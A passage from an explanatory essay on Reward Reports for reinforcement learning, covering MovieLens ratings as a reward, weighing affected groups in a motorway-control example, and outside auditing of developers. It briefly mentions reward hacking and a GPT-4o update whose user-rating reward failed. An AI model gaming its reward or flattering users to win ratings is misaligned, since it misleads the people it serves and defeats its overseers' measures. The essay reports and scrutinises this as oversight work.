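Each rank runs from 0 to 1, and popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. A film with ranks of 0.90 and 0.20 scores 0.83, so it appears below one with ranks of 0.85 and 0.90, which scores 0.855. The team added popularity in version 4 because it had evidence that the blend made users more satisfied. It also counts logins and monthly users but doesn't optimise for them, whereas a commercial platform might well base its reward mainly on those figures.

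Ratings come closer to what people value than watch time does, but they take more effort to collect. MovieLens once required new users to rate 15 films first. This took them 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6 per cent never finished. Users also rate only films that they have seen and that the site has shown them, so the system influences its own data.

The MovieLens report lists no known reward hacking. This is only mildly reassuring, because the site records when people rate a film, not when they watch it. According to the report, this makes it hard to detect how recommendations affect viewing. The stakes are also low for a small research site that doesn't sell people's attention to advertisers, so the lack of known reward hacking may not carry over to a large commercial site.

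### Whose objective counts?

The people affected by a system may want different things from it. Suppose the motorway controller saves 1,000 drivers half a minute each but delays 60 lorry drivers by five minutes each. Total travel time falls by 200 minutes. But the lorry drivers may not accept that saving other people half a minute each justifies their delay, and the total leaves out the effect on residents who now hear lorries at night.

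Inverse reward design doesn't settle how to weigh one group's interests against another's, because the posterior describes what one designer wanted. A car could apply worst-case planning to groups of people instead of to rewards sampled from the posterior, and choose the drive whose least satisfied group does best. That would give lorry drivers more protection, but it would also commit the designer to a view of fairness and to a common scale for comparing lost minutes with lost sleep.

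A Reward Report at least makes the disagreement visible. Designers have to name the groups affected and state how each can object, so others can point out if a group is missing. Gilbert and colleagues hope courts, regulators and civil society organisations would use the reports this way. The template has no rule for weighing the lorry drivers against the residents, and it probably shouldn't, but someone with the authority to decide still has to weigh them.

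### Who checks the developer?

A document has little effect if nobody reads it closely. The traffic example contains errors that careful readers should have caught. It gives 1,800 as the number of 0.2-second steps in a one-hour simulation, when the correct number is 18,000. It also traces the diesel problem to version 0.3 of the report, although the changelog first mentions it in version 0.4. Neither error matters for an invented system, but a mistake in the length of a real planning horizon could. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* gives examples but does not test the template, so it is unknown whether teams that fill it in end up with better rewards.

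A developer that writes its own report also chooses the metrics, the thresholds and which failures to mention. In the traffic example, Caltrans decides whether the public's comments go into the next version. Gilbert and colleagues recommend that outside bodies oversee reinforcement learning systems in safety-critical fields and use the reports to audit them. Auditors would also need access to the system's data, since they can't learn about an outcome from a report that omits it.

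In 2025 and 2026, some developers disclosed parts of what a Reward Report would contain. OpenAI explained GPT-4o's reward based on user ratings only after the update had failed. DeepSeek's list of unsuccessful attempts for R1 is closer to the record of rejected alternatives that Gilbert and colleagues want. Verma's account of the coding agent comes closest to a changelog, but it covers experiments with no users, so there was little commercial reason to keep the failures private.
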